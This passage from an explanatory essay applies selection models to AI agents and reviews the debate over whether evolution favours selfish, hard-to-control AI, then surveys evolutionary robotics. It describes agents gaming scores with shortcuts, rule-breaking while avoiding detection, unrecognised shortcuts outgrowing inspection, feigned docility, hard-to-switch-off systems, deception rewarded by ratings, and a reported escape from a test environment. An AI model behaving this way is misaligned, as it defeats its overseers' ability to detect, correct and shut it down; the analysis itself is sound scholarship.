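| 10 | 27.8 | 97.4 | 47.5 |
| 20 | 12.9 | 93.6 | 45.0 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 45.8 | 37.8 |
| 100 | under 0.01 | 0.7 | 27.0 |

A company could easily misread the middle column. After ten generations, 97 percent of the agents still refuse to take shortcuts, and the trait looks stable. By generation 50, fewer than half refuse, although the advantage of taking shortcuts has not changed. The fall begins slowly because the covariance is small when almost all agents are alike.

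In these examples the shortcuts themselves raise the score, but the equation requires only that the trait be correlated with the number of copies, whatever the cause. Suppose that 90 of 100 agents refuse shortcuts and that one of the other ten acquires a better search tool, which raises its fitness to 1.5 while the rest stay at 1.0. If copies inherit the whole harness, that agent's descendants make up 97 percent of the population after twenty generations, and the share of agents that refuse shortcuts falls below 3 percent. If a refusing agent had acquired the tool first, that share would have risen to 99.7 percent. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Recombination weakens it, because a refusing agent can then acquire the tool without the rest of the other agent's harness.

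A trait omitted from the score can therefore also spread. Agents that refuse shortcuts may finish more tasks in the long run if their code causes fewer failures in later tasks. The covariance is then positive, even though nobody scores refusal.

### Decay without selection against the trait

A rule can also disappear from most of a population when it has no effect on the score. Suppose that refusing doesn't change an agent's score, but editing removes the refusal rule from 2 percent of copies of agents that have it and restores it in 0.1 percent of copies of agents that don't. This kind of bias is common because many more random changes would break a working rule than create one. If every agent refuses at the start, about 16 percent will refuse after 100 generations. The share then settles near 0.001/(0.001 + 0.02), or 4.8 percent, where losses and restorations balance. The transmission term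 accounts for this decline because the covariance is zero on average.

A trait can spread or disappear by chance, even when nothing favors or disfavors it. Suppose that in a population of 20 agents, each new agent copies a randomly chosen parent without any editing. If 18 of them have the rule, some will leave two or three copies by luck and others none. Eventually, in nine runs out of ten on average, every agent has the rule, and in the remaining run it is permanently lost. Biologists call this process genetic drift, and it is faster in small populations. The chance that two randomly drawn agents differ in the trait halves about every 14 generations with 20 agents, and about every 1,400 with 2,000. Because w counts the copies that parents actually leave, drift contributes to the selection term in a single run but averages out over many runs.

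Researchers can tell these causes apart by repeating the evolution with parents chosen at random instead of by score. If the rule still declines in nearly all runs, the editing is biased against it. If it disappears in some runs and spreads through the whole population in others, the cause is drift. If it declines only when parents are chosen by score, the cause is selection.

### Eigen's error threshold

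Selection can preserve a useful trait despite continual copying errors, but only up to a limit. The chemist Manfred Eigen derived this limit in 1971 while studying how the first self-copying molecules could have kept their information.

Consider a best variant with L inherited elements, all of which it needs for its advantage. Each element has a probability u of changing at each copying, independently of the others, so a copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL). Let every other variant have a fitness of 1 and the best variant a fitness of σ. The best variant can persist only if it leaves more than one perfect copy for each copy that a rival leaves, so σe^(−uL) must be greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives the limit

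L < ln(σ)/u.

With an advantage of 1.1 and an error rate of 0.001, the limit is 0.0953/0.001, or about 95 elements. A variant with 200 elements would copy itself perfectly only 82 percent of the time. Since 1.1 × 0.82 is about 0.90, the variant would decline by about a tenth per generation once it was rare, even though it remained fitter than all its rivals. Halving the error rate doubles the limit to 191. Increasing the advantage has less effect because the limit is proportional to the advantage's logarithm. At the original error rate, a limit of 191 elements would require an advantage of 1.21.

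Organisms raise the limit by copying accurately. *The Selfish Machine* gives a raw error rate of about one in 100,000 for each letter of DNA. After proofreading and repair, it cites a rate of at most one in ten billion per replication in cells with nuclei. With an advantage of 1.1, the formula allows about 9,500 letters at the higher error rate and 950 million at the lower one.

A rule has an advantage of 1 if the fitness function omits it and it has no side effects on the score. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so selection can't maintain even one such element, however low the error rate. Accurate copying makes the rule last longer, but nothing restores it once it is lost.

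### Edits written by a language model

A computer can copy an agent's files without any errors, so changes come mainly from deliberate edits. These fit Eigen's model only loosely, because the model assumes that elements change independently. A language model may rewrite a hundred lines together and leave every other file untouched. Suppose an agent has 95 elements, and one copy in 1,000 has all of them rewritten while the other 999 are perfect. The average error rate per element is still 0.001, but 99.9 percent of copies are perfect, compared with 91 percent under independent errors. The formula puts this agent right at its limit, although it is actually far from it.

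A language model's edits also depend on what the code does. A model given a comment explaining why a safety check exists may leave the check alone through thousands of edits, or may delete it because it appears to make a task fail. If the same model edits every lineage, it will tend to make the same mistake in all of them, so a large population protects less than it would against independent errors. It is also unclear what to count as an element, since paraphrasing an instruction may leave its effect unchanged while dropping a "not" can reverse it.

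*The Selfish Machine* adds two differences that concern AI development as a whole. Developers replace large parts of a system at once, and they borrow from competitors, which tangles lineages that would otherwise branch like a family tree. Borrowing can bring back a lost rule from another lineage, which Eigen's model excludes. It can also spread a harmful change much faster than inheritance alone would.

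The Price equation still applies to such edits, because it follows from its definitions alone. Their combined effect goes into the transmission term, but the equation doesn't predict the size of that term. An engineer would have to measure it, for example by having the language model make a thousand edits without selection and counting how many leave the rule working.

### Hendrycks on selfish AI

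The Price equation does not refer to genes or organisms. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) uses this generality to argue that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that the most influential systems will then probably be selfish. By "selfish" he means behaviour, intentional or not, that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it.

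The equation requires only that successive versions resemble one another, not that they be literal copies. Hendrycks points out that a model trained from scratch still resembles its predecessors when developers reuse the earlier models' architecture, data and training environments.

Hendrycks's main argument that selection favors selfishness is that constraints put agents at a disadvantage. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and more. It may break the law very rarely, but it does better whenever breaking the law would help and nobody would notice. If this happens in one task out of a hundred and doubles the result of that task, the average advantage is 1.01, as in the right-hand column of the table. Selection then takes about 190 generations to do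 what an advantage of 1.1 does in twenty. Hendrycks doesn't consider this much of a delay, because he expects AI generations to be short, possibly with several in a few minutes.

He lists other traits that could spread without being good for people. An AI that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. An AI deeply embedded in a company's daily work is harder to switch off than one that stands alone, so more of its kind will remain in service. This last process doesn't require new copies. Suppose a company has 100 agents, half of them easy to remove, and makes no new ones. Each month it retires 5 percent of the easily removed agents and 1 percent of the others. After two years, the share of agents that are hard to remove has grown from 50 to 73 percent. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that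 such differences in survival are enough for Darwinian evolution. A company that controls copying therefore doesn't fully control selection.

Hendrycks compares generations of AI to argue that competition already erodes safety. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Later systems taught themselves and became more capable but much harder to understand, and language models have abilities that their developers discovered only after release. This history shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, as one would expect from the Price equation if opaque systems performed better. It doesn't show that the systems became selfish in any ordinary sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts AIs as selfish if they help people build more intelligent but less interpretable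 AIs, because this reduces human control. The trend is evidence of selfishness under that definition, but it doesn't imply that AIs will work for their own survival.

Hendrycks also has to explain why AIs wouldn't evolve cooperation, as many animals have. Animals may help relatives, who share their genes, or partners who will return the favour. He argues that these mechanisms are unlikely to protect people from more capable AIs, and that some developers will build less altruistic agents even if others don't. He accepts that unprecedented economic and political coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

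### Boudry and Friederich on domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but object that Hendrycks needs a narrower kind of selection to reach his conclusion. Wild animals tend to be selfish because only their own survival and reproduction determined which of them left descendants. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and dogs that attack humans are often killed or kept from breeding. Selection in the wild and selection by breeders both involve variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, but they produce opposite temperaments.

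Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated while people control its reproduction, as breeders do, and feral once it escapes that control. Current AI is domesticated in this sense because companies decide which systems to develop and release. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI weapons to be as lethal as possible. But developers will try to weed out systems that seem deceitful or hungry for power, which would normally put such systems at a disadvantage.

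In the coding-agent example, a little weeding out might be enough. If the company discards a proportion q of the agents that take shortcuts in each generation, their fitness falls to 1.1 × (1 − q), which is less than 1 once q exceeds about 9 percent. An inspection that catches only one offender in ten would therefore be barely enough to cancel a 10 percent advantage, lowering their fitness to 0.99. However, the inspection would have to look for shortcuts. A breeder who counts only finished tasks loses the agents that refuse to take shortcuts at the rate given in the table, despite having full control of reproduction.

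Boudry and Friederich say that competition between companies doesn't change the argument much, because its effect depends on which traits the market rewards. Flying became safer while airlines competed, since passengers wanted safety and regulators and courts punished failures. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that helped to bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power became safer as well. These cases disprove the general claim that competition makes technology more dangerous, but they are a weaker basis for predictions about AI, for two reasons that Boudry and Friederich themselves give. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list its possible failures as they can for a reactor, and engineers don't understand a neural network as well as they understand an aircraft.

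They reply that opacity is an old problem, since breeders worked for thousands of years without any knowledge of DNA. Yet one of their own examples also supports the other side. Breeding sometimes reactivated dormant genes in potatoes and made the plants poisonous. The breeders controlled every cross and did not select for poison, but they had not been checking for it either.

Much of the disagreement with Hendrycks comes from conflating the weakening of a constraint with the emergence of a drive to survive and dominate. A constraint can weaken under any selector, human or not, if agents without it score better. A drive to survive and dominate is a complex new trait, and Boudry and Friederich have good reason to say that it would need either a designer or many generations of selection for survival itself. Hendrycks's example of the two companies supports the weakening of constraints much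 more strongly than the emergence of such a drive.

### Müller, Steels and Szathmáry on breeding for ability

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that breeding will stay under control in "Evolvable AI" (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, PNAS, April 2026). They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves evolve (definition reproduced by The Living Library). Boudry quotes the paper's main objections to domestication and answers them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026). PNAS published his condensed version of the essay as a letter, "Domesticated, not feral", in July 2026.

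The central objection is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people control other species largely because they are more intelligent. Breeding cows to give more milk does not make them harder to control, but selecting AI systems for cognitive ability is, in the words that Boudry quotes, "closing the very gap that enables human control".

Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Developers have selected them for strength for decades, and they now far surpass grandmasters without being any harder to control. So ability in one domain can grow enormously without producing a desire to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, and anyone can check whether a move is legal. An agent that edits code and uses the internet has many more ways to break a rule, and its evaluators may not recognize them all. The chess example therefore doesn't show whether programs selected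 for general ability would remain controllable.

Müller and colleagues mention a trade-off between usefulness and controllability that makes breeding riskier. The April paper also warns that any imperfect attempt to contain an evolving system will select for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Inspection of the coding agents could have this effect. Suppose that 90 percent of them refuse shortcuts, 9 percent take shortcuts that the inspectors can recognize, and 1 percent take shortcuts that they can't. The inspectors discard a fifth of the recognizable offenders in each generation, which lowers their fitness from 1.1 to 0.88. After twenty generations the recognizable offenders have fallen from 9 to 0.7 percent of the population, so the inspection seems to have worked, but the unrecognizable offenders have grown from 1 to 7 percent. After fifty generations they make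 up 57 percent.

Boudry and Friederich consider a similar case, in which AIs pretend to be docile to get through selection. They find the argument close to circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. The agents in this example happen to take shortcuts that nobody checks for, so they don't have to hide anything on purpose. But Boudry and Friederich add that the trait would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and that condition does apply here. Inspectors who learned to recognize the new shortcuts after twenty generations could still reverse the trend.

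A second objection in the April paper is that control is already dispersed. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility, and a platform may then select the same systems for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people bred dogs without a central plan, and their varied wishes produced many kinds of dog, so dispersed control may even make a single selfish type less likely.

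Whether variety helps depends on how freely copies move between selectors. Suppose three groups of customers use the coding agents, and shortcuts give a fitness of 1.1 with two of the groups and 0.9 with the third, which dislikes them. If each group keeps its own stock of agents, and half of each stock refuses shortcuts at first, the share that refuses rises to 89 percent in the third group after twenty generations. If all three groups draw on a shared stock and count equally, the average fitness of shortcuts is 1.033, and the share that refuses falls to 34 percent for everyone. Dog breeds stay distinct only because breeders prevent most crosses. Open-weight models have no such barrier, although users can choose to stay with a version they trust.

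The parties also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether it evolved or arose in training, gives AI systems leverage over people and could help them gain the ability to replicate with inherited variation. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), answers that biological deception serves something with a stake in the outcome. A moth's misleading wing pattern helps the genes for that pattern spread, but he argues that a deployed language model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. He thinks such models only appear to deceive, because they learned from text by people who deceive. He may be right about where the behavior comes from, but his claim about future copies is empirical, and it fails wherever developers choose among versions by users' ratings. If misleading answers get better ratings, versions that give them will leave more successors,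 whether or not the system has interests of its own.

### What each side assumes

| | Who controls copying | Which traits raise fitness | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Companies and states, under competition that limits their choices | Performance, apparent usefulness, being hard to switch off | Weaker constraints and selfish AI |
| *The Selfish Machine* | Developers, with customers and regulators influencing their choices | Usefulness, obedience, and safety where people demand it | No general trend to selfishness unless AI goes feral |
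| Müller, Steels and Szathmáry | Many people now, possibly the systems themselves later | Cognitive ability, then whatever later users reward | Weakening control, even under breeding |

Researchers could test the assumptions about fitness with records of which versions people copy. For each set of competing versions, they would need each version's number of successors and its result on a fixed test of the constraint. A negative covariance between breaking the constraint and leaving successors, across several companies, would support Boudry and Friederich, while a positive one would support Hendrycks, at least on the loss of constraints. The lineage records that Rana and Singh want developers to keep could provide some of this information.

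A developer could use the same records to check whether selection is responsible. Suppose the developer tests twenty archived versions and finds that deception has increased. If it rose gradually because the more deceptive version in each set kept winning, the selection term explains the increase. If it jumped in one version after a change in training, and less deceptive competitors did no worse, transmission caused the increase, and better breeding rules would have done little to prevent it.

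The claim about cognitive ability needs a different test. Researchers could breed agents for ability alone, plant the same number of rule violations in the work of early and late versions, and count how many the evaluators find. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry would expect the evaluators to miss more in the late versions' work. If better tools let the evaluators find just as many there, breeding for ability wouldn't necessarily erode control.

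More direct evidence of an ecosystem scenario would be copies that no person decided to make, that pass on their differences, and that persist or spread because of them. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say that it makes a transition to uncontrolled evolution possible. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay cites a 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such an escape shows a loss of control over behaviour, but selection would also have required some of the agents or their altered copies to outlast others because of how they differed.

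Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, supports the general point that domestication can be reversed, even in species whose domestic traits hinder them in the wild. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, without a permanent winner, because parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He admits one exception, the large animals that human hunters drove to extinction, but attributes it to the hunters' far greater intelligence. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear that AI will gain this same advantage. Boudry answers that feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated ones of similar ability, but this assumes that the domesticated ones remain under control.

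Müller and colleagues would not wait for such observations, citing the precautionary principle that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle ignores what people lose when a useful technology is delayed, and gives the example of deaths from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented. He still supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

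## Experiments with robots designed by evolution

The warehouse robot, the coding agents and their scores in the earlier examples were invented. Some researchers have evolved real robots and then changed the lighting, the floor plan or the robot itself to test whether the behaviour would last outside the conditions it had evolved in.

### The Khepera experiment

In *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, Floreano and Mondada (1994) ran an entire evolutionary process on a physical robot without human intervention. The robot, a Khepera, is a disc 55 millimetres across with two independently driven wheels. It has eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects, six on one side and two on the other. It drove around a looped corridor 8 to 12 centimetres wide while a cable connected it to a workstation that ran the genetic algorithm.

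The controller was a neural network with eight inputs, one per sensor, and two outputs, one per motor. The outputs also fed back into the output layer, so the robot's next movement depended on its recent movements as well as on its sensors. In each generation, 80 controllers were tested one at a time on the same robot. Each controlled the robot for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds. The robot then moved at random wheel speeds for five seconds so that the next controller would not start where the previous one had stopped. Each controller took 29 seconds, and each generation took about 39 minutes.

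At every step the workstation calculated

Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i),

where V is the average speed of the two wheels regardless of direction, Δv is the difference between their signed speeds, and i is the reading of the most active sensor. Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. The table applies the formula to five invented runs, taking the robot's top speed of 80 millimetres per second as V = 1.

| Run | V | Δv | i | Φ |
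|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at 48 mm/s, walls at some distance | 0.60 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| Gentle curve, wheels at 48 and 40 mm/s | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| Spinning on the spot at full speed, in the open | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pushing against a wall at full speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Standing still in the open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the middle factor, the spinning robot would score 1, about twice as much as the straight run. Without the last factor, the robot pushing against the wall would score 1, and without V, the motionless robot would too. Because of the square root, even slight turning lowers the score substantially. In the gentle curve, the wheel speeds differ by only 5 percent of the possible range, but the middle factor reduces the score by 22 percent.

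Most controllers in the first generations spun on the spot, and the best crept forward at about 2 millimetres per second. By about the 50th generation, the best ones were completing laps without touching the walls. The full 100 generations took 65 hours.

The robots evolved two behaviours that the formula did not specify. In every run they evolved to drive with the six-sensor side in front, because those that drove the other way got stuck in corners. They also never exceeded 48 millimetres per second, even when Floreano and Mondada extended the evolution to 200 generations. At top speed, the robot would have travelled 24 millimetres between sensor readings, and a centred robot has only 12.5 millimetres of free space on each side in the narrowest part of the corridor.

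Floreano and Mondada then tested some of the best controllers among unfamiliar objects, in full sunlight and on other Khepera robots whose sensors responded slightly differently. All the controllers still avoided the obstacles. This is good evidence that they keep working after small changes, although the account omits the number of trials and every robot was the same model. Avoiding obstacles was also part of the score, so selection had favored it throughout.

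### Behaviour that the score left out

In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada later removed the factor for straight motion, leaving Φ = V(1 − i). A robot spinning in the open could now get close to the maximum score at every step. But they also gave the robot a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps and painted a black patch in one corner, under a light, where the battery recharged instantly. A robot could live for up to 150 steps, and they divided its total score by 150 however long it lived. A robot that spun until its battery ran out could therefore score at most 50/150, or 0.33, while they estimated that the best achievable score was about 0.7.

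After 240 generations, which took ten days, the best controller drove the robot back to the patch when about a tenth of its charge was left and sent it off again at once, crossing the arena in nearly straight lines. Recharging and driving straight both helped a robot to score for longer in this arena, although the formula did not reward either. In the Price equation's terms, both behaviours covaried positively with the number of copies a controller left.

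Such behaviour depends on the environment that made it useful. With the light off, the robot spent its last 18 steps circling in the middle of the arena. When Floreano and Mondada put small obstacles in the arena from the start, the robots did not learn to reach the patch regularly. The researchers also tried adding the obstacles only after the robots had learned to find the patch. After almost 1,000 hours of evolution, the best controllers could reach it from only a few starting positions.

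Floreano reports a better outcome in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*. Evolved homing controllers adapted very rapidly to important changes in their surroundings, but they did so through further evolution. An owner who copies one controller into a thousand robots and stops evolving it can't count on that recovery.

### The reality gap

Evolving obstacle avoidance on a physical robot took sixty-five hours, and a harder task might need thousands of generations, so most researchers evolve controllers in simulation and transfer the best ones to a robot. Controllers often perform worse after the transfer, a loss known as the reality gap. For example, a simulated foot may grip a floor on which the real foot slips, and selection will favour a gait that relies on the extra grip.

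In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) proposed making simulations deliberately crude. The designer roughly models only the few interactions between robot and world that the task needs. Everything else in the simulation changes at random from one trial to the next, so a controller that relies on it scores well only some of the time. The modelled interactions also vary a little between trials, which favours controllers that tolerate errors in the model. The timing of the variation matters because, in earlier experiments by Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey, controllers learned to use noise that was always present in the simulation and failed on the real robot, which had less noise.

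One of Jakobi's tasks used a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. A light shone from the left or right as the robot drove down the corridor, and at the junction it had to turn towards the side where the light had been. His simulation contained no junction, so the simulated robot drove down one corridor and then jumped to the middle of another, facing a wall. The simulation did not model the opening that would be behind the robot in the real maze, and instead varied the sensor readings from that area randomly between trials. The program had about 300 lines and simulated more than 17 months of driving (45 million seconds) in about four hours. Jakobi ran one of the evolved networks on a real Khepera 60 times, and it turned the correct way every time. Twenty of these runs were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, although the simulated corridors were all at least 13 centimetres wide.

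His other task shows that evolution on a physical robot doesn't guarantee lasting performance either. At the University of Sussex, Harvey, Husbands and Dave Cliff had evolved controllers on a camera-carrying robot, suspended from an overhead frame, that approached a white triangle and ignored a square. These controllers failed when the room lighting changed, and failed completely under a set of flashing lamps. Jakobi's simulation modelled only the brightness ranges of the shapes and the walls, and varied the exact values unpredictably within those ranges. The network he transferred to the robot reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials with the lamps flashing. His method made the search harder, and he had to replace the original type of network because it never became reliable in the simulation. The designer must also know beforehand which interactions the task needs.

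The transferability approach uses an ordinary simulator and learns which simulated results are likely to hold on the real robot. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes a function that takes a description of a solution and estimates how well the simulation matches reality for it. The algorithm tests a few controllers on the robot, fits the function to the differences between simulation and reality, and then selects for both a high simulated score and a good expected match. Suppose that gait A travels 1.2 metres in simulation with a predicted error of 0.7 metres, gait B travels 0.9 metres with an error of 0.1, and gait C travels 0.8 metres with an error of 0.3. The algorithm can discard C, because B is better on both counts, but it keeps A and B as different compromises between distance and accuracy.

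In their main experiments, Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux applied this method to a small wheeled robot in a T-maze and to a four-legged robot with eight motors. About ten tests on each physical robot were enough to find good controllers, whereas the Khepera experiment used 8,000 controller tests over 100 generations. Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues applied the same idea to a DARwIn-OP humanoid in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*. The estimates come from tests on a particular robot and floor, so new hardware or terrain would require new tests.

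In *Embodied Evolution* (2002), Richard Watson, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack evolved controllers on real robots instead of in simulation. Eight robots shared a pen with a lamp, and each carried one genome. A robot gained virtual energy by reaching the lamp. Robots with more energy broadcast copies of their genes more often and were less likely to accept genes from others, so good controllers spread through the group without a central computer to rank them. The evolved controllers outperformed one the researchers had designed by hand. Testing eight robots at once saved time, but all eight learned in the same pen, and the Sussex robot's trouble with lighting suggests that this can be a serious limitation.

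Another response to the reality gap is to give the network less direct contact with the hardware. *Abstraction, Sensory-Motor Coordination, and the Reality Gap in Evolutionary Robotics* (Scheper and de Croon, 2017) studies controllers that receive preprocessed sensor data and issue high-level commands, such as a desired speed, which a conventional control loop carries out. The loop can correct for some of the differences between motors. However, the network can use only the information and movements that its designers make available.

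### Evolved bodies

Changing a robot's body usually changes which controller suits it, so engineers can't always design the two separately. *Evolutionary robotics*, a 2015 review, presents evolution as an attractive method for design problems that don't divide into smaller ones. In *Evolving Complete Agents using Artificial Ontogeny*, Bongard and Pfeifer used a single genome to evolve a simulated robot's body and its neural network controller together. The genes switched one another on and off as the body grew.

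Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack built physical robots from designs evolved in simulation in their GOLEM project, described in *Automatic Design and Manufacture of Robotic Lifeforms* (2000). The genomes specified bars, linear motors and simple neural networks, and the fitness function measured how far a machine moved. A 3D printer made the bodies of three machines, and people snapped in the motors. The distances below cover the same number of control cycles, with the physical results adjusted for the smaller size of the printed machines.

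| Machine | Distance in simulation (cm) | Physical distance (cm) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 | nearly 100% |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 | 27% |

Lipson and Pollack attributed the losses to limbs slipping on the floor. The pusher was by far the best in simulation, so a builder who could afford only one machine would have chosen it and missed the one that travelled farthest in reality. Three machines are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the hypothesis of Koos, Mouret and Doncieux that the highest simulated scores often come from exploiting errors in the simulator.

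Building every candidate removes this problem but takes much longer. In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (2015), Luzius Brodbeck, Simon Hauser and Fumiya Iida used a robot arm to assemble small moving machines from modules, test them and design the next ones. The arm built 500 machines. Selection relied on real movement from the start, although only on the floor of the test area.

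The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, which British and Dutch universities began in 2018, combined the two methods. A printer makes a robot's skeleton, and a robotic arm attaches ready-made wheels, joints and sensors. Each new robot then practises before it is evaluated, because a controller inherited from differently shaped parents may not suit its body. The researchers planned for physical robots to breed with simulated ones, and this prospect has led to ethical proposals for controlling robot reproduction. Most of the project's published evolution took place in simulation, so the project is stronger evidence that machines can build evolved designs than that physical robots can evolve over many generations.

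Researchers have tested more recent robots on rougher ground. In *Reconfigurable Legged Metamachines That Run on Autonomous Modular Legs* (2025), Chen Yu, Sam Kriegman and colleagues built robots from legs that each have their own motor, battery and computer. They searched a compact encoding of possible leg arrangements and built some of the unusual bodies they found. The robots moved quickly over unstructured terrain and kept working after damage that would disable most legged machines. Much of this durability comes from the human-designed module rather than from evolution, since a detached leg is still a complete robot.

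Generative models have started to propose bodies too. *Text2Robot* (2025), by Ryan Ringel, Boyuan Chen and colleagues, uses a text-to-3D model to turn a written description into a body shape. An algorithm fits real motors and electronics into the shape, and then evolution and training improve the body and its controller. The group printed four-legged robots that walked, and the process took about a day. In *LASeR* (2025), a language model plays a larger part by proposing new variants during the search, but the soft robots it designs exist only in simulation. A language model may propose more sensible bodies than random mutation does, but its suggestions don't show whether a foot will slip. The appropriate test is still GOLEM's comparison of the distances travelled in simulation and in reality.

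### Recovery from damage

An ordinary evolutionary run produces one solution, which may be useless if the robot breaks a leg. An algorithm can instead store many good but different solutions. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) describes a method that evolves many walking gaits in a single run. Each gait competes only with similar ones, so a fast gait doesn't eliminate a slower one of a different kind. The method also uses the transferability approach to favour gaits that should work on the physical robot.

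In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015), Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret used a repertoire of gaits to help a six-legged robot recover from damage. They described each gait by the share of time that each leg touched the ground. Five levels per leg gave 5^6 = 15,625 combinations, and the algorithm kept the fastest gait it found for each one. In about 40 million simulated tests of an undamaged robot, it found gaits for about 13,000 of the combinations.

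After an injury, the robot tries the stored gait with the highest predicted speed, measures the result and revises its predictions for similar gaits. It does not need to diagnose what has broken. Suppose gaits X and Y both rely on the left front leg, with predicted speeds of 0.32 and 0.30 metres per second, while gait Z hardly uses that leg and has a predicted speed of 0.27. If X reaches only 0.05, the algorithm also lowers its prediction for Y and tries Z next. The search stops when a tested gait reaches at least 90 percent of the highest speed still predicted for any gait. If Z reaches 0.25 and no prediction exceeds 0.27, the threshold is at most 0.243, so the robot keeps Z.

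Cully and colleagues tested the robot intact and with five kinds of damage, including missing legs. It usually found a working gait in less than two minutes. With the same damage, the new gaits were about three to seven times as fast as the standard gait. A robot arm also learned to compensate for 14 kinds of joint damage. These results are among the strongest evidence in evolutionary robotics that performance can survive a change of body. The legged robot could still walk, using a different gait, because the archive held alternatives that had not been the best before the damage.

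However, the search compares gaits only by speed. If the original gait also kept a camera steady or protected a fragile load, the replacement might not. To preserve those properties, an engineer would have to include them in the recovery score or remove unsuitable gaits from the repertoire.

With the 2015 method, the robot had to stop its work while it searched. Konstantinos Chatzilygeroudis, Vassilis Vassiliades and Mouret addressed this in *Reset-Free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2018). Their robot chooses each action from a stored repertoire while it heads for a target, taking nearby obstacles into account. Without human help, a damaged six-legged robot recovered most of its ability to move around an arena. The repertoire still came from a simulation of the intact robot, so recovery depends on some stored movement being useful in the damaged body.

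### What small samples can establish

A few dozen trials can be enough to rule out luck. If Jakobi's robot had been guessing at the junction, its chance of making 60 correct turns in a row would have been 1 in 2^60. But a robot that fails in 5 percent of trials would complete a set of 60 without failure about once in twenty sets. For the triangle task, 195 successes in 200 trials are compatible with a true success rate between about 94 and 99 percent.

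These figures measure how reliable one network was in each task under the tested conditions, not how often a new evolutionary run would produce one as good. The published fitness curves for the Khepera experiment average three runs. Even if one run in five failed on average, all three runs would succeed about half the time.

Choosing the controller with the highest score also overstates its performance. If 80 controllers are equally good, but luck in their starting positions makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of the 80 will appear to be about 0.12 better than it is. On average, this advantage will disappear in a new test. Researchers who want to measure retained performance therefore need to test the winner again in trials that were not used to select it.

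An engineer can't predict from many trials in one room how a robot will perform in a very different one. Pinville, Koos and colleagues, in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, distinguish robustness (performing well in conditions close to those used for selection) from broader generalization. Most successes with fixed controllers are examples of robustness, such as coping with sunlight in place of a lamp or with a corridor two centimetres narrower than before. The tasks were also limited. According to *Competitive Relative Performance and Fitness Selection for Evolutionary Robotics* (2003), nobody had yet shown that evolution could produce complex robot controllers in the general case, and scoring methods were the main obstacle.

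The experiments provide less evidence about goal preservation. Khepera's score rewarded obstacle avoidance, and the battery made recharging worthwhile, so neither behaviour had to survive selection against it. A direct test could start with robots that already avoid a marked area of the floor. They would then continue to evolve under a score that counts only distance, in an arena where the shortest route crosses that area. Repeated runs would show how quickly the robots start to cross it, and comparison runs with randomly chosen parents would show how much of that change selection causes.

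## Experiments in which goals evolve

The Khepera robots inherited ways of behaving, and the experimenters wrote the function that scored them. In other experiments, agents also inherit a standard for judging how well they are doing, and they learn from those judgments. This standard is the closest thing to a goal that researchers have put into a genome. It passes from parent to child with mutations, so researchers can observe whether it lasts over generations.

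### Inherited judgements

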